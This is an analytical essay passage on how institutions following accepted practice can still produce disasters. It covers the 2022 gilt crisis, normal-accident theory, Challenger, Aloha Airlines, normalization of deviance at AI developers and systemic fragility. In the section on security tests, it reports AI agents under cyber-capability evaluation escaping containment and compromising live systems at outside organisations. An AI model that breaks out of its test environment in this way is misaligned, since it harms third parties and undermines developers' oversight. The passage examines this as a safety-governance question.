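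The Bank announced on 28 September that it would buy long-dated gilts for a limited time. The yield on 30-year gilts, which moves in the opposite direction to their price, fell by more than a percentage point that day. Cunliffe (2022) explained in a second letter that the Bank later added index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, because LDI funds were selling large amounts of them in a smaller market. In total it bought £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones over 13 days. Breeden reports that LDI funds used the time to raise more than £40 billion and to sell more than £30 billion of gilts. By 12 January 2023 the Bank had sold all the gilts it bought, at a profit, according to a letter from its governor (Bank of England, 2023).

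Nobody can know what would have happened without the purchases. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected talk of a widespread collapse of pension funds. The Bank also had a strong incentive to present its intervention as necessary. Still, it bought only £3.7 billion of gilts in its first six operations, which suggests that yields fell so far at first mainly because investors stopped fearing forced sales.

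### Accepted practice or too much borrowing?

Breeden blames the crisis on "poorly managed leverage". The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee criticised the borrowing in *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023) and said regulators had paid too little attention to its dangers. CISI, a professional body for investment professionals, reports that the committee wanted far stricter limits on leverage if schemes kept using it.

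The industry argues that each scheme behaved sensibly. Jonathan Camfield, a partner at a pension consultancy, said in LCP's *Strong case for further improvements to the regulation of pension scheme investment* (2023) that schemes may well have made decisions that "made sense in isolation" but affected the whole financial system. His firm advises pension schemes, so he is not neutral, but the written standards of the time support his claim. Cunliffe says that regulatory tests and firms' own risk management had assumed yields would rise by at most one percentage point over such a short period. Yields rose by 1.6 points in a few days according to Cunliffe, and by 1.3 according to Breeden. The largest daily rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points.

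Critics of the leverage can accept all of this, since a common standard can permit too much borrowing. None of these accounts identifies a broken rule that caused the forced sales, so the case mostly belongs under "followed". That classification is weakest for the pooled funds. They could need cash within days from clients who had a week or more to pay, an obvious problem that a careful manager could have spotted without predicting the size of the shock.

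Regulators had also seen part of the danger. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole system, said in 2018 that LDI funds' borrowing needed monitoring. It tested whether large pension schemes could meet collateral calls after a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, but Cunliffe told Parliament that the Bank had not run stress tests on the LDI funds themselves. The Bank did not directly regulate these funds, their managers or the pension schemes. Two other British regulators shared responsibility for the schemes and managers, and most of the funds were based abroad.

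### Rules for the whole system

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole safe, while ordinary (microprudential) supervision assesses each firm separately. In the bank example, a macroprudential regulator might make every bank build up equity of 7 on assets of 100 in good times, but keep the legal limit on assets at 20 times equity. A 1 per cent fall in prices would leave assets of 99 and equity of 6, and a second would leave 98.01 and 5.01. Assets would be within the limit after both falls, so no bank would have to sell.

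The extra equity helps only if banks may use it. If the regulator treated the original ratio of 7 to 100 as a minimum at all times, the first price fall would force each bank to sell assets worth about 13. Authorities therefore have to relax some rules in a crisis. Danielsson and Shin give an example from September 2001, when Britain suspended a test that required life insurers to remain solvent after a further 25 per cent fall in the stock market. Insurers might otherwise have sold shares to pass the test.

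Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral from both, face a similar choice. Breeden (2025), in *A system-wide approach to system-wide resilience*, says their collateral requirements should cover the risk without costing too much or rising too sharply in a crisis. A clearing house that asks for more collateral in calm times can avoid suddenly demanding more in a crisis, but its customers will press it to ask for less.

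Evidence on how well this works is mixed. In an April 2026 speech summarised by investingLive (2026), Breeden said that the financial system had withstood a pandemic, wars and energy crises over six years. She credited much of this to reforms after 2008, especially banks' larger reserves of capital and cash. In a Bank of England stress test of clearing houses, extra demands for initial collateral would have drained a net £7 billion from the system, with only £1.2 billion of that falling on non-bank firms. PostTrade 360's *BoE stress test UK CCPs fit but concentration costs raise questions* reports that the Bank found this manageable, although some non-bank firms might still have to sell assets.

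The six years that looked calm included two emergencies, in March 2020 and September 2022, which central banks ended by intervening in government bond markets. Banks withstood both partly because the trouble had moved outside the banking system. Breeden said in 2022 that countries had made less progress on borrowing by non-banks, and in 2026 that risk had moved to less regulated and less transparent areas. Her 2025 speech cites a finding that in more than 70 per cent of one type of lending against US government bonds, lenders demanded no safety margin. The Financial Policy Committee has recommended a resilience standard for LDI funds, but Breeden acknowledges in *The building blocks of resilience* that the committee has no direct regulatory responsibility for them.

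The financial cases support the general argument better than the simulations of insurers did, because real institutions followed accepted rules and real markets stopped working normally. But as with the 2008 crisis, there is no sign that the damage was permanent. Share prices recovered from the 1987 crash within about two years, and the gilt market was working again within weeks.

These recoveries depended on a buyer outside the spiral. A central bank faces no margin calls and can create the money it spends. A similar spiral could start outside finance, for example if governments banned food exports during a shortage and each ban raised prices for countries that had not yet imposed one. A central bank cannot create grain, so stopping that spiral would take stockpiles or an agreement to keep trading.

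## How organisations can fail while following their procedures

Danger can come from many institutions acting alike or reacting to each other, but a single organisation can also fail while its staff follow its procedures. Among sociologists, Charles Perrow attributed such failures to the structure of complex systems, John Downer attributed them to the limits of engineering knowledge, and Diane Vaughan described how people slowly come to accept what they once treated as a warning. Michael Power, who studies auditing, warned that keeping records can replace managing risk. The four accounts often appear together, but they differ on whether the people involved were following accepted practice.

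### Accidents that come from the structure of a system

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor's core melted on 28 March 1979. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced misleading instrument readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, by cutting back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made the accident worse.

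Perrow argued that such accidents need two conditions. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading between parts. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand how it fails even if they can't stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

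A complex system can have serious accidents even when each combination of faults that could cause one is very unlikely. Suppose a plant has 2,000 parts that can each develop a small fault, and any particular trio of faults has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring together in a given year. There are about 1.3 billion possible trios, so three faults will coincide somewhere in the plant slightly more than once a year on average. Nearly all of these coincidences are harmless, but if one trio in 10,000 is dangerous, the plant will have a serious accident about once in 7,500 years, and a world with 400 such plants will have one about every 19 years. No designer could examine all 1.3 billion trios beforehand to find the dangerous ones.

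Perrow used "normal" to mean unavoidable, not common. In the purest case, according to the entry, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Such an accident would directly support the argument about institutions. Three Mile Island is a doubtful example because, although the operators followed their training, people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, according to the same entry.

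Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. The entry excludes the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Perrow also concluded from Bhopal, where escaping gas killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, that catastrophes are hard to produce. A catastrophe like Bhopal requires a large release, the wrong wind and a crowd nearby that has had no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions were missing. If killing thousands of people takes that much bad luck, an accident that does global harm should be rarer still, unless the technology can spread the harm by itself.

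### Departures that come to seem normal

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

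Vaughan's study of this decision introduced the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its safety norms as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this happened at NASA. Engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings for years, and it seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and people who wanted to delay a flight increasingly had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas earlier the burden had been to prove that it was safe.

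A run of successes is weak evidence about a rare failure. If a fault destroyed one flight in 30, the chance of 20 safe flights in a row would still be about 50 per cent.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, and were not "amoral calculators" who knowingly accepted the danger. Their sincerity does not show that they followed accepted practice. The approvals went through the proper channels, but managers accepted evidence that would once have been a reason to stop. Engineers were still applying that stricter standard the night before the launch, and following it would have saved the crew. The disaster therefore looks more like a breach of sound practice that nobody recognised than a failure of sound practice itself.

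Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, suggests another interpretation, that engineers could not have known before the accident which departures from predictions mattered, because complex machines always depart from them in many small ways. This may be true of the earlier flights, but it is less convincing for the last one, because the engineers had identified in their warning both the part that would fail and the weather that would make it fail.

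### Well-founded beliefs that prove false

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) presents this as an "epistemic accident", which occurs because a technical assumption is false even though people had good reasons to believe it.

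Boeing's engineers expected cracks in the fuselage to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. As a second defence, they divided the skin into 10-inch squares with straps that would redirect a tear, so that it opened a flap around one panel and released the pressure safely. The design could tolerate a crack up to 40 inches long. But on the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks around neighbouring rivet holes suddenly joined into a crack longer than 40 inches.

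Boeing had tested the design thoroughly. It pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. It also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, which tore safely, as predicted. The engineers chose blades because they believed a broken engine would cause the worst rupture. The tests therefore relied on the same beliefs as the design and could not show that those beliefs were wrong.

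The fuselage that Boeing pressurised was also new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, flew short routes in salty air, and had flaws in the bonding between its metal sheets that had let in salt water. Testers can control only some of the unlimited number of conditions that might matter. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance, and Downer argues that it has no satisfactory solution.

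Boeing met every certification requirement, which makes the Aloha accident a better example of failure under good practice than Three Mile Island or Challenger. The example is still imperfect, because the official investigators called the airline's maintenance programme deficient. Aloha protested that the aircraft complied with all the relevant rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Downer notes that the investigators' report led to few sanctions, if any.

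The combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never happen again, but an epistemic accident will keep happening until someone finds the false belief behind it. When a de Havilland Comet airliner crashed into the sea in 1954, investigators could not work out why. Another Comet failed in the same way within four months, and investigators only then discovered that stress was building up at the corners of the aircraft's square windows.

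Downer attributes much of aviation's safety today to this kind of learning. Manufacturers have kept to similar designs for decades, so lessons from old crashes still apply to new aircraft. A new technology has no such history, and tests cannot fully make up for the lack of one. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer applies the argument to nuclear reactors, deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence, according to the publisher's summary.

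His most alarming example is a bacterium called SDF20. In the 1990s, a German company altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added waste containing the live bacterium to soil samples planted with wheat, and the wheat died within two weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency had done its initial tests in sterile soil, which could not show whether the bacterium affected living soil organisms. Elaine Ingham, who led the research, told a New Zealand royal commission in 2001 that field trials could have allowed the bacterium to spread around the world and destroy crops.

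Ingham withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials after other scientists denied it, and she accepted that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer still finds it plausible that the agency could have caused a worldwide disaster while following its protocols. That would have required the bacterium to survive outdoors, displace its natural relatives and kill plants in most kinds of soil, none of which the wheat experiment tested. The experiment is good evidence that an approved test can miss a serious hazard, but very little evidence that the harm would have been global.

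Downer argues that the flood defences that failed in the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them. Regulators then checked the defences with models based on the same mistaken assumption about the largest possible earthquake. He also acknowledges criticism that the plant had fallen behind the science by the time the tsunami arrived. A design that follows accepted practice can therefore come to breach it just because its owner doesn't update it as knowledge improves.

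*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is much more sceptical that accidents can be unforeseeable. It argues that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind Three Mile Island, Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but social, political and economic conditions kept anyone from acting. This fits Challenger well but Aloha less well. Engineers knew that some early 737s cracked, but they did not expect the cracks to join up between inspections.

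### Records in place of safety

Drawing on Power, Kroll and colleagues describe a more mundane danger, which is that people can carry out risk management for its own sake, so that it no longer reduces risk.

Suppose a chemical company must review 200 hazards a year, but its engineers have time to investigate only 20 of them properly. If inspectors count completed reviews, the engineers can satisfy the rule without hiding anything by reviewing all 200 superficially, but they would break it by reviewing only 20 thoroughly. They may even know that the reviews are poor, but anyone who stops to do one properly will leave others unfinished.

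Inspectors can also miss dangers that the records don't show. According to *Accidents, Normal*, government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. They returned after the leak, described the plant as a disaster in waiting and fined the company. They may have missed the danger the first time, or hindsight may have made the same plant look worse, and either possibility is a reason to be cautious about trusting a clean inspection report.

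Power's charge is compatible with perfect compliance. But it explains why an organisation fails to notice or remove a danger, not where the danger comes from, so it needs to be combined with a hazard from another source. The four accounts also lead to different remedies:

| Account | Condition for failure | Did people follow accepted practice? | Would stricter enforcement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
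| Perrow | Complexity and tight coupling | Yes, in the pure case | Not much |
| Vaughan | Repeated departures with no visible harm | No, they drifted away from it | Yes, if it restored the original norm |
| Downer | A reasonable but false belief that the tests do not expose | Yes | Not until someone finds the error |
| Power | Rewards for records instead of results | Yes, formally | It could make matters worse |

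Downer's account therefore supports the argument most directly, and so does Perrow's where a real accident fits it. Vaughan's supports it less directly, by explaining how people can depart from sound practice while believing they are still following it.

### How a harmful practice spreads among staff

*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how the same harmful behaviour becomes common in an organisation. In the model, each member has a threshold, which is the amount of pressure it takes for them to do something harmful. Rules, incentives and hierarchy supply some of that pressure all the time, and the rest comes from colleagues who are already behaving that way.

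Harris and Topaz assume that the standing pressure alone never pushes anyone over the threshold. For each member i, θᵢ is the remaining gap between that pressure and the threshold. An outside shock, such as a budget cut or an order from above, then pushes a few people into harmful behaviour, and anyone who starts does not stop.

The institution can withstand any shock that hits up to k people if, and only if,

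Tₖ(i) < θᵢ for every member i

where Tₖ(i) is the combined pressure from the k colleagues who influence member i most. Suppose four colleagues can put pressures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on an employee whose gap is 1.2. None of them could push her over the threshold alone, but the first two together exert a pressure of 1.4, which is enough. The institution might be safe against a shock to any one person, but not to any two.

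In this model, a "cascade" means that at least one more person joins in, so an institution that fails the test will not necessarily collapse. How far the behaviour spreads depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Harris and Topaz illustrate this with a simpler model, in which people join once enough others have. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually all ten join. If five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the average threshold is the same (4.5), but the behaviour stops at five people.

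In the model, colleagues have to respond to each other to work together, but this responsiveness can spread bad practice as well as good. An institution can coordinate its members safely only if the resulting pressure stays below the gap of its most easily influenced member.

These are proofs about a model, and the paper does not fit the model to a real institution. Harris and Topaz say that the rule against stopping describes a single episode and does not mean that real harm is permanent. Their assumption about standing pressure matters more here, because it excludes from the main results any institution whose ordinary rules are enough to make people do harm without an outside shock or bad example. That is the situation closest to harm from following procedures.

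### Drift among AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They compare these companies with the organisations involved in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety work on the FAA's behalf. When the agency's engineers raised concerns about the process, their managers overruled them.

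Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these histories and argue that all four are present at AI developers:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. For AI developers, much of it comes from competition with each other.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat a lack of disasters as proof of safety. Developers may do this when a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble after release.
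- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from people who could act on it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. A safety team may find a problem but work too far from those who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves organisations checking themselves. AI developers largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

The strongest claim in "How Normal Institutional Practices Could Lead to Existential Catastrophe" is that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. The three cases do not establish this. Barkett and colleagues report that operators at Three Mile Island had developed informal workarounds far removed from the written procedures, which means they were not fully complying. This account is also hard to reconcile with Perrow's view that the operators did what they had been trained to do. At Boeing,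 according to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities. The cases do support a narrower claim, that an organisation can complete the formal steps of a safety process after the process has stopped working.

Compliance also means less in a new industry. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. We learn very little from a developer's compliance with this baseline. Developers' published safety policies are a better test, although the companies can revise these too.

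All three cases are also disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and say that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. Estimating the danger would also require data on organisations that had the same problems but avoided disaster. *Accidents, Normal* similarly criticises accident investigators for blaming the conditions they find at a damaged plant without checking how many undamaged plants had them.

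The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is general. It probably is, but a condition this common can't be a very good predictor of which organisations will fail.

*How Normal Institutional Practices Could Lead to Existential Catastrophe* acknowledges that it has no "smoking gun" for drift at AI companies. Safety researchers have left several companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but these facts fit learning as well as drift. The paper proposes checking whether policies change after new safety evidence, which would suggest learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. The two may be hard to separate, because a competitor's new model is often also new evidence about what AI can do.

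Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers know far more about the risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They argue that awareness will not help much if the organisations stay the same, but admit that this is easier to claim than to verify.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

Some incidents in 2026 provided more direct evidence for this argument. Before releasing a model, developers assess its danger by testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. These tests are supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents undergoing evaluation escaped containment and compromised live systems outside the company. The incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases in which security tests reached real organisations.

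Testing models for dangerous abilities is accepted practice, and in these cases the test itself caused the harm. But the decision to run a test should be judged separately from how the test was contained. If a developer's rules required isolation and somebody set up the environment incorrectly, the incident broke those rules, and better checks could have prevented it. If the environment met the rules and the model behaved in a way that nobody had reason to expect, the incident was closer to one of Downer's epistemic accidents. Without an independent standard for containment, "disputed" is the safest label for these cases.

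If one outside firm built or ran the tests for more than one of the developers, a single error could explain several disclosures, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update affected thousands of customers. Each developer might have followed normal practice by hiring a specialist, and the incidents would be evidence of a common-cause failure. If the developers made the same mistake separately, the incidents would instead suggest that the whole industry's methods were poor.

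### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years without a major accident. Researchers who study these "high-reliability" organisations have looked at aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out why. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits these researchers found, which include backup systems, constant training (often in simulations), a culture in which people watch for small signs of trouble, and the priority of safety over other goals.

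Perrow thought that tight coupling required central control, because failures spread too fast for discussion, while complexity required decisions by people close to the problem. He concluded that an organisation could not fully have both. High-reliability researchers argue that it can combine the two by setting goals centrally, training everyone in them and then letting people on the spot decide.

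Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organisations change over time. In their account, a reliable organisation gradually drifts from its written procedures as staff find quicker ways of working. The looser arrangement works until an emergency requires close coordination, which staff are no longer prepared for. This account is plausible, but it could make the high-reliability theory impossible to refute. If an organisation stops counting as highly reliable when it begins to drift, its accidents can never count against the theory.

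Shrivastava and colleagues add that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if an accident is likely to take longer than the system's lifetime. In the invented example above, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious accident, which its owner could reasonably accept. But society has 400 such plants and can expect two accidents in the same 40 years, so somebody still needs to deal with the risk even if each owner can ignore it.

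In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents, has poorly defined concepts, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy. Perrow agreed that normal accidents were rare, so the first objection does little to weaken the theory. The charge of vagueness is more serious. Perrow counted accidents caused by a faulty cargo door on the DC-10 airliner as normal accidents, but Downer, who broadly accepts the theory, says that they do not fit Perrow's own definition because they came from one faulty part.

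Downer replies that a category can be useful even when people disagree about its members, and that Perrow's theory identifies accidents that even good management cannot prevent. The only complete protection against them is not to build certain systems. A government could adopt that policy, but it would need to know which systems to avoid, and Perrow gave no units for measuring complexity or coupling.

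The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using accidents and near misses from the US nuclear-weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high-reliability theory inadequate. He found that training was ineffective and that organisations often failed to learn from accidents because they were protecting their own interests. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices may do more harm than good, since each one adds new ways for parts to interact. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in such a device.

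The entry presents this comparison from the normal-accident side, but the records can be read another way. In a near miss, some safeguards failed, but something still prevented the worst outcome. High-reliability researchers can attribute this to the remaining safeguards, and their critics to luck. The absence of accidental nuclear war does not settle which is right.

Hopkins objects that bringing group interests into Perrow's theory replaces the theory instead of extending it. The objection matters because, in Sagan's account, organisations often put production pressure and what the entry calls "macho" values ahead of safety. Sagan's findings are good evidence that organisations with terrible weapons can be less careful than they claim, but weaker evidence that they would fail even if everyone followed sound procedures.

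## How ordinary choices make linked systems fragile

Institutions can also worsen a disaster they didn't cause. If a government lets its grain reserves shrink, for example, more people may go hungry in the next drought.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods usually separate the event from the conditions that let it do damage. The earthquake is a hazard, the source of harm. Badly built houses are a vulnerability, the weakness that lets the hazard do damage. Exposure is the contact between the two, which exists if the houses stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues apply this scheme to the largest risks:

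Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable, might be so extreme that the other two factors hardly matter. But a much smaller shock could also lead to the worst outcome if it struck a sufficiently vulnerable society.

Suppose a city of 100,000 homes has a 2 per cent chance of a flood each year, and a flood would destroy 10 per cent of the homes, so the average loss is 200 homes a year. The city then builds a dam that halves the chance of a flood. People feel safer, so builders stop raising houses above ground level and the council stops repairing the old flood walls. A flood would now destroy 30 per cent of the homes, so the average loss rises to 300 a year. The dam's engineers could truthfully report that the hazard has halved, but vulnerability has tripled, so the risk has risen by half.

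These figures are invented, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate real ones. They note that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how the factors are related. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research, also warns against plugging numbers into such formulas. He adds two factors, people's capacity to cope and their response to the event, which can help or make matters worse.

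Real estimates would be hard to make because a system's vulnerability depends on the threat. A power grid that can survive any storm may still fail in a cyberattack. The factors also affect each other, as when the dam led people to neglect the walls. The scheme is a useful checklist for a planner who would otherwise look only at the river, but it can't show whether the world as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

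The formula also implies that there is no risk without a hazard. Liu and colleagues agree that a vulnerable system needs a trigger, although the trigger may be too small for anyone to notice. Cooke says that complex systems can change suddenly with no outside trigger. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because small shocks happen all the time. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent fall in prices was enough to make the banks start selling.

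### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about, and match three of the four kinds to a legal concept.

| Kind | Source | Legal concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence itself | None | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | A failure to act | Omission | There is no working defence against asteroids |
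| Active | Insufficient or misdirected action | Negligence | A national power grid is centralised and uniform |
| Intentional | A weakness that someone keeps on purpose | Intention | An intelligence service keeps a software flaw secret so that it can use it |

They divide the passive and active kinds further into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. The uniform power grid is a built vulnerability, because a solar flare could damage all of it in the same way. So is the world's reliance on the same few strains of staple crops, which an engineered disease could attack. The corn blight of 1970, which arose naturally, did this on a smaller scale. A third example is Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in computer chips used all over the world.

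Their institutional examples include bureaucracies whose narrow interests block cooperation on known dangers, and regulators who rely on probability estimates that understate the chance of rare extreme events. They also worry that practices and ideas are becoming more alike across the world. If every country organises its hospitals or food supply in the same way and that way fails, no country has a working alternative for the others to copy.

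The legal label "negligence" fits many of these examples badly. Liu and colleagues define it as action without appropriate care to prevent foreseeable harm, but they also describe active vulnerabilities as by-products or unintended consequences of human activity. A by-product can be harmful even if everyone took appropriate care. For example, chip designers made computers faster by having processors guess which instructions would come next and start on them early. The designers could hardly have been negligent about an attack on this feature that nobody had thought of.

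They also consider it negligence to build complex systems whose failure is unavoidable, citing Perrow. But in Perrow's purest cases, no one did anything seriously wrong.

The label of negligence matters because negligence is a breach of accepted standards. Uniform grids and crops that resulted from it would be only indirect evidence that normal practices can lead to catastrophe. It would be better to judge the decision to adopt a practice separately from the decision to keep it. Farmers who planted the best available crop acted reasonably, and so did the designers of the chips. But if somebody later finds a weakness and a cheap repair, leaving the weakness unrepaired may well be negligent. Liu and colleagues include failures to repair known weaknesses, and they are right to call those negligent.

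People sometimes knowingly accept danger. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, some argued for abandoning the city. The US government instead spent billions on rebuilding it, knowing that it would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues argue that survival is often not the main consideration in societies' decisions. They do not condemn such choices, which people make for legitimate reasons of culture, history or livelihood.

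### The fragile world hypothesis

The four categories describe existing weaknesses, and Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect more. It proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

The reasoning begins with a simple formula for a system that needs every one of its N parts to work. If part i has a chance Fᵢ of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

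1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If the system has ten parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing that year. With 100 such parts, the chance is about 63 per cent, even though each part is just as reliable.

Manheim illustrates this with farming. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow one. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips, an internet connection and software on remote servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may no longer know what feed is in stock or how much to order, because nobody keeps paper records any more.

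The formula exaggerates the danger for any system that has backups. If each of the 100 parts had an independent backup with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing would drop from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. So a complex system can be very reliable if someone pays for the backups and makes sure they don't share a weakness with the parts they replace. Manheim acknowledges that modern computer networks are robust for this reason, and that their designers had to plan for it.

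He expects companies to buy too little of this protection because they pay the full cost and get only some of the benefit. Suppose a spare plant would cost a company £2 million a year. Without it, the company has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breakdown that would cost it £100 million and cost everyone who relies on it another £400 million. The spare plant is worth £5 million a year to society but only £1 million a year to the company, so a sensible manager won't build it. If the company is worth only £60 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so the plant is worth just £0.6 million a year to them.

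This part of the theory supports the argument about institutions well, because a manager can follow ordinary investment rules, break no standard, and still leave other people less safe. Economists would call resilience a public good because it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Regulators can correct for this by requiring spare capacity, as they do with banks' capital, but they first have to know where it is missing.

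Manheim's hypothesis extends Bostrom's idea of a vulnerable world, in which humanity eventually invents something that destroys civilisation by default. In a fragile world, each invention can be a real improvement, and the harm comes from how much people depend on all of them together. Better policing might stop a terrorist from using a dangerous invention, but it wouldn't help against a collapse that nobody intended. Manheim recommends more research funding for technologies that make systems resilient.

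### Why people don't notice the danger

Manheim's hypothesis depends heavily on the assumption that fragility is hard to find. If engineers could predict each failure, they could guard against it cheaply. But they design backups for the faults they expect, and then cut the cost of those backups too. For example, a hospital generator with two days of fuel only covers power cuts shorter than that.

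Buyers may also not know what they depend on. Carmakers had tried to reduce supply-chain risk by buying metallic paint from several suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all of those suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim cites later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

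Partial safety measures can add to the problem. A company that has an outage every month soon learns which of its systems depend on each other. If it spends enough to limit outages to one every 20 years, it may add hundreds of dependencies in the meantime. By then it will have scrapped its older equipment, and the staff who could run that equipment will have retired. Manheim says the system could be four or five steps past the point where it was safe, which would make it impossible to return to that point soon enough.

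This could lead to a general collapse only if three further conditions hold. People must be unable to replace the complex systems with simpler ones, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and one failure must either set off others or come from a component that many systems share. Manheim finds each condition plausible and gives some evidence for it, but does not estimate the chance that all three hold.

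The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis less informative than it looks. A society with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year would have about a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within 1,000 years and would almost certainly collapse within 10,000, even if it never became more fragile. Showing that technological progress adds to the danger would require estimating how fast fragility grows and comparing that with how fast people find and repair weaknesses. Manheim doesn't give a rate, and he says the risk in modern farming is probably not yet critical.

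Slow change is also difficult to address because people get used to it. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018), the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann calls dangers of this kind "unsexy" and many of the dangers that people regard as existential "sexy" by comparison. In Cooke's summary, a sexy danger, such as an asteroid strike or a hostile AI takeover, arrives suddenly, belongs to an established academic field and has technology as its cause or cure. An unsexy danger builds up gradually, crosses several fields and comes mostly from human behaviour. People adjust their idea of what is normal as it grows, and no existing institution is responsible for it.

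This describes the trouble with shared suppliers and shrinking reserves well. But Kuhlemann (2019), in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, goes further, suggesting that the unsexy dangers may be far more urgent than some or all of the others. Neglect alone can't show that, since people also neglect many things that don't matter much. Her main example, human overpopulation, is a contentious choice. Climate change, which Cooke lists as unsexy, now has international treaties and a large scientific panel devoted to it, so slow dangers don't always escape attention.

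### Tainter on the cost of complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter described how sensible decisions use up a society's reserves. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure that all take money and energy to maintain. The early additions are usually well worth it because people start with the cheapest solutions. Later additions take as much money and energy, or more, and achieve less.

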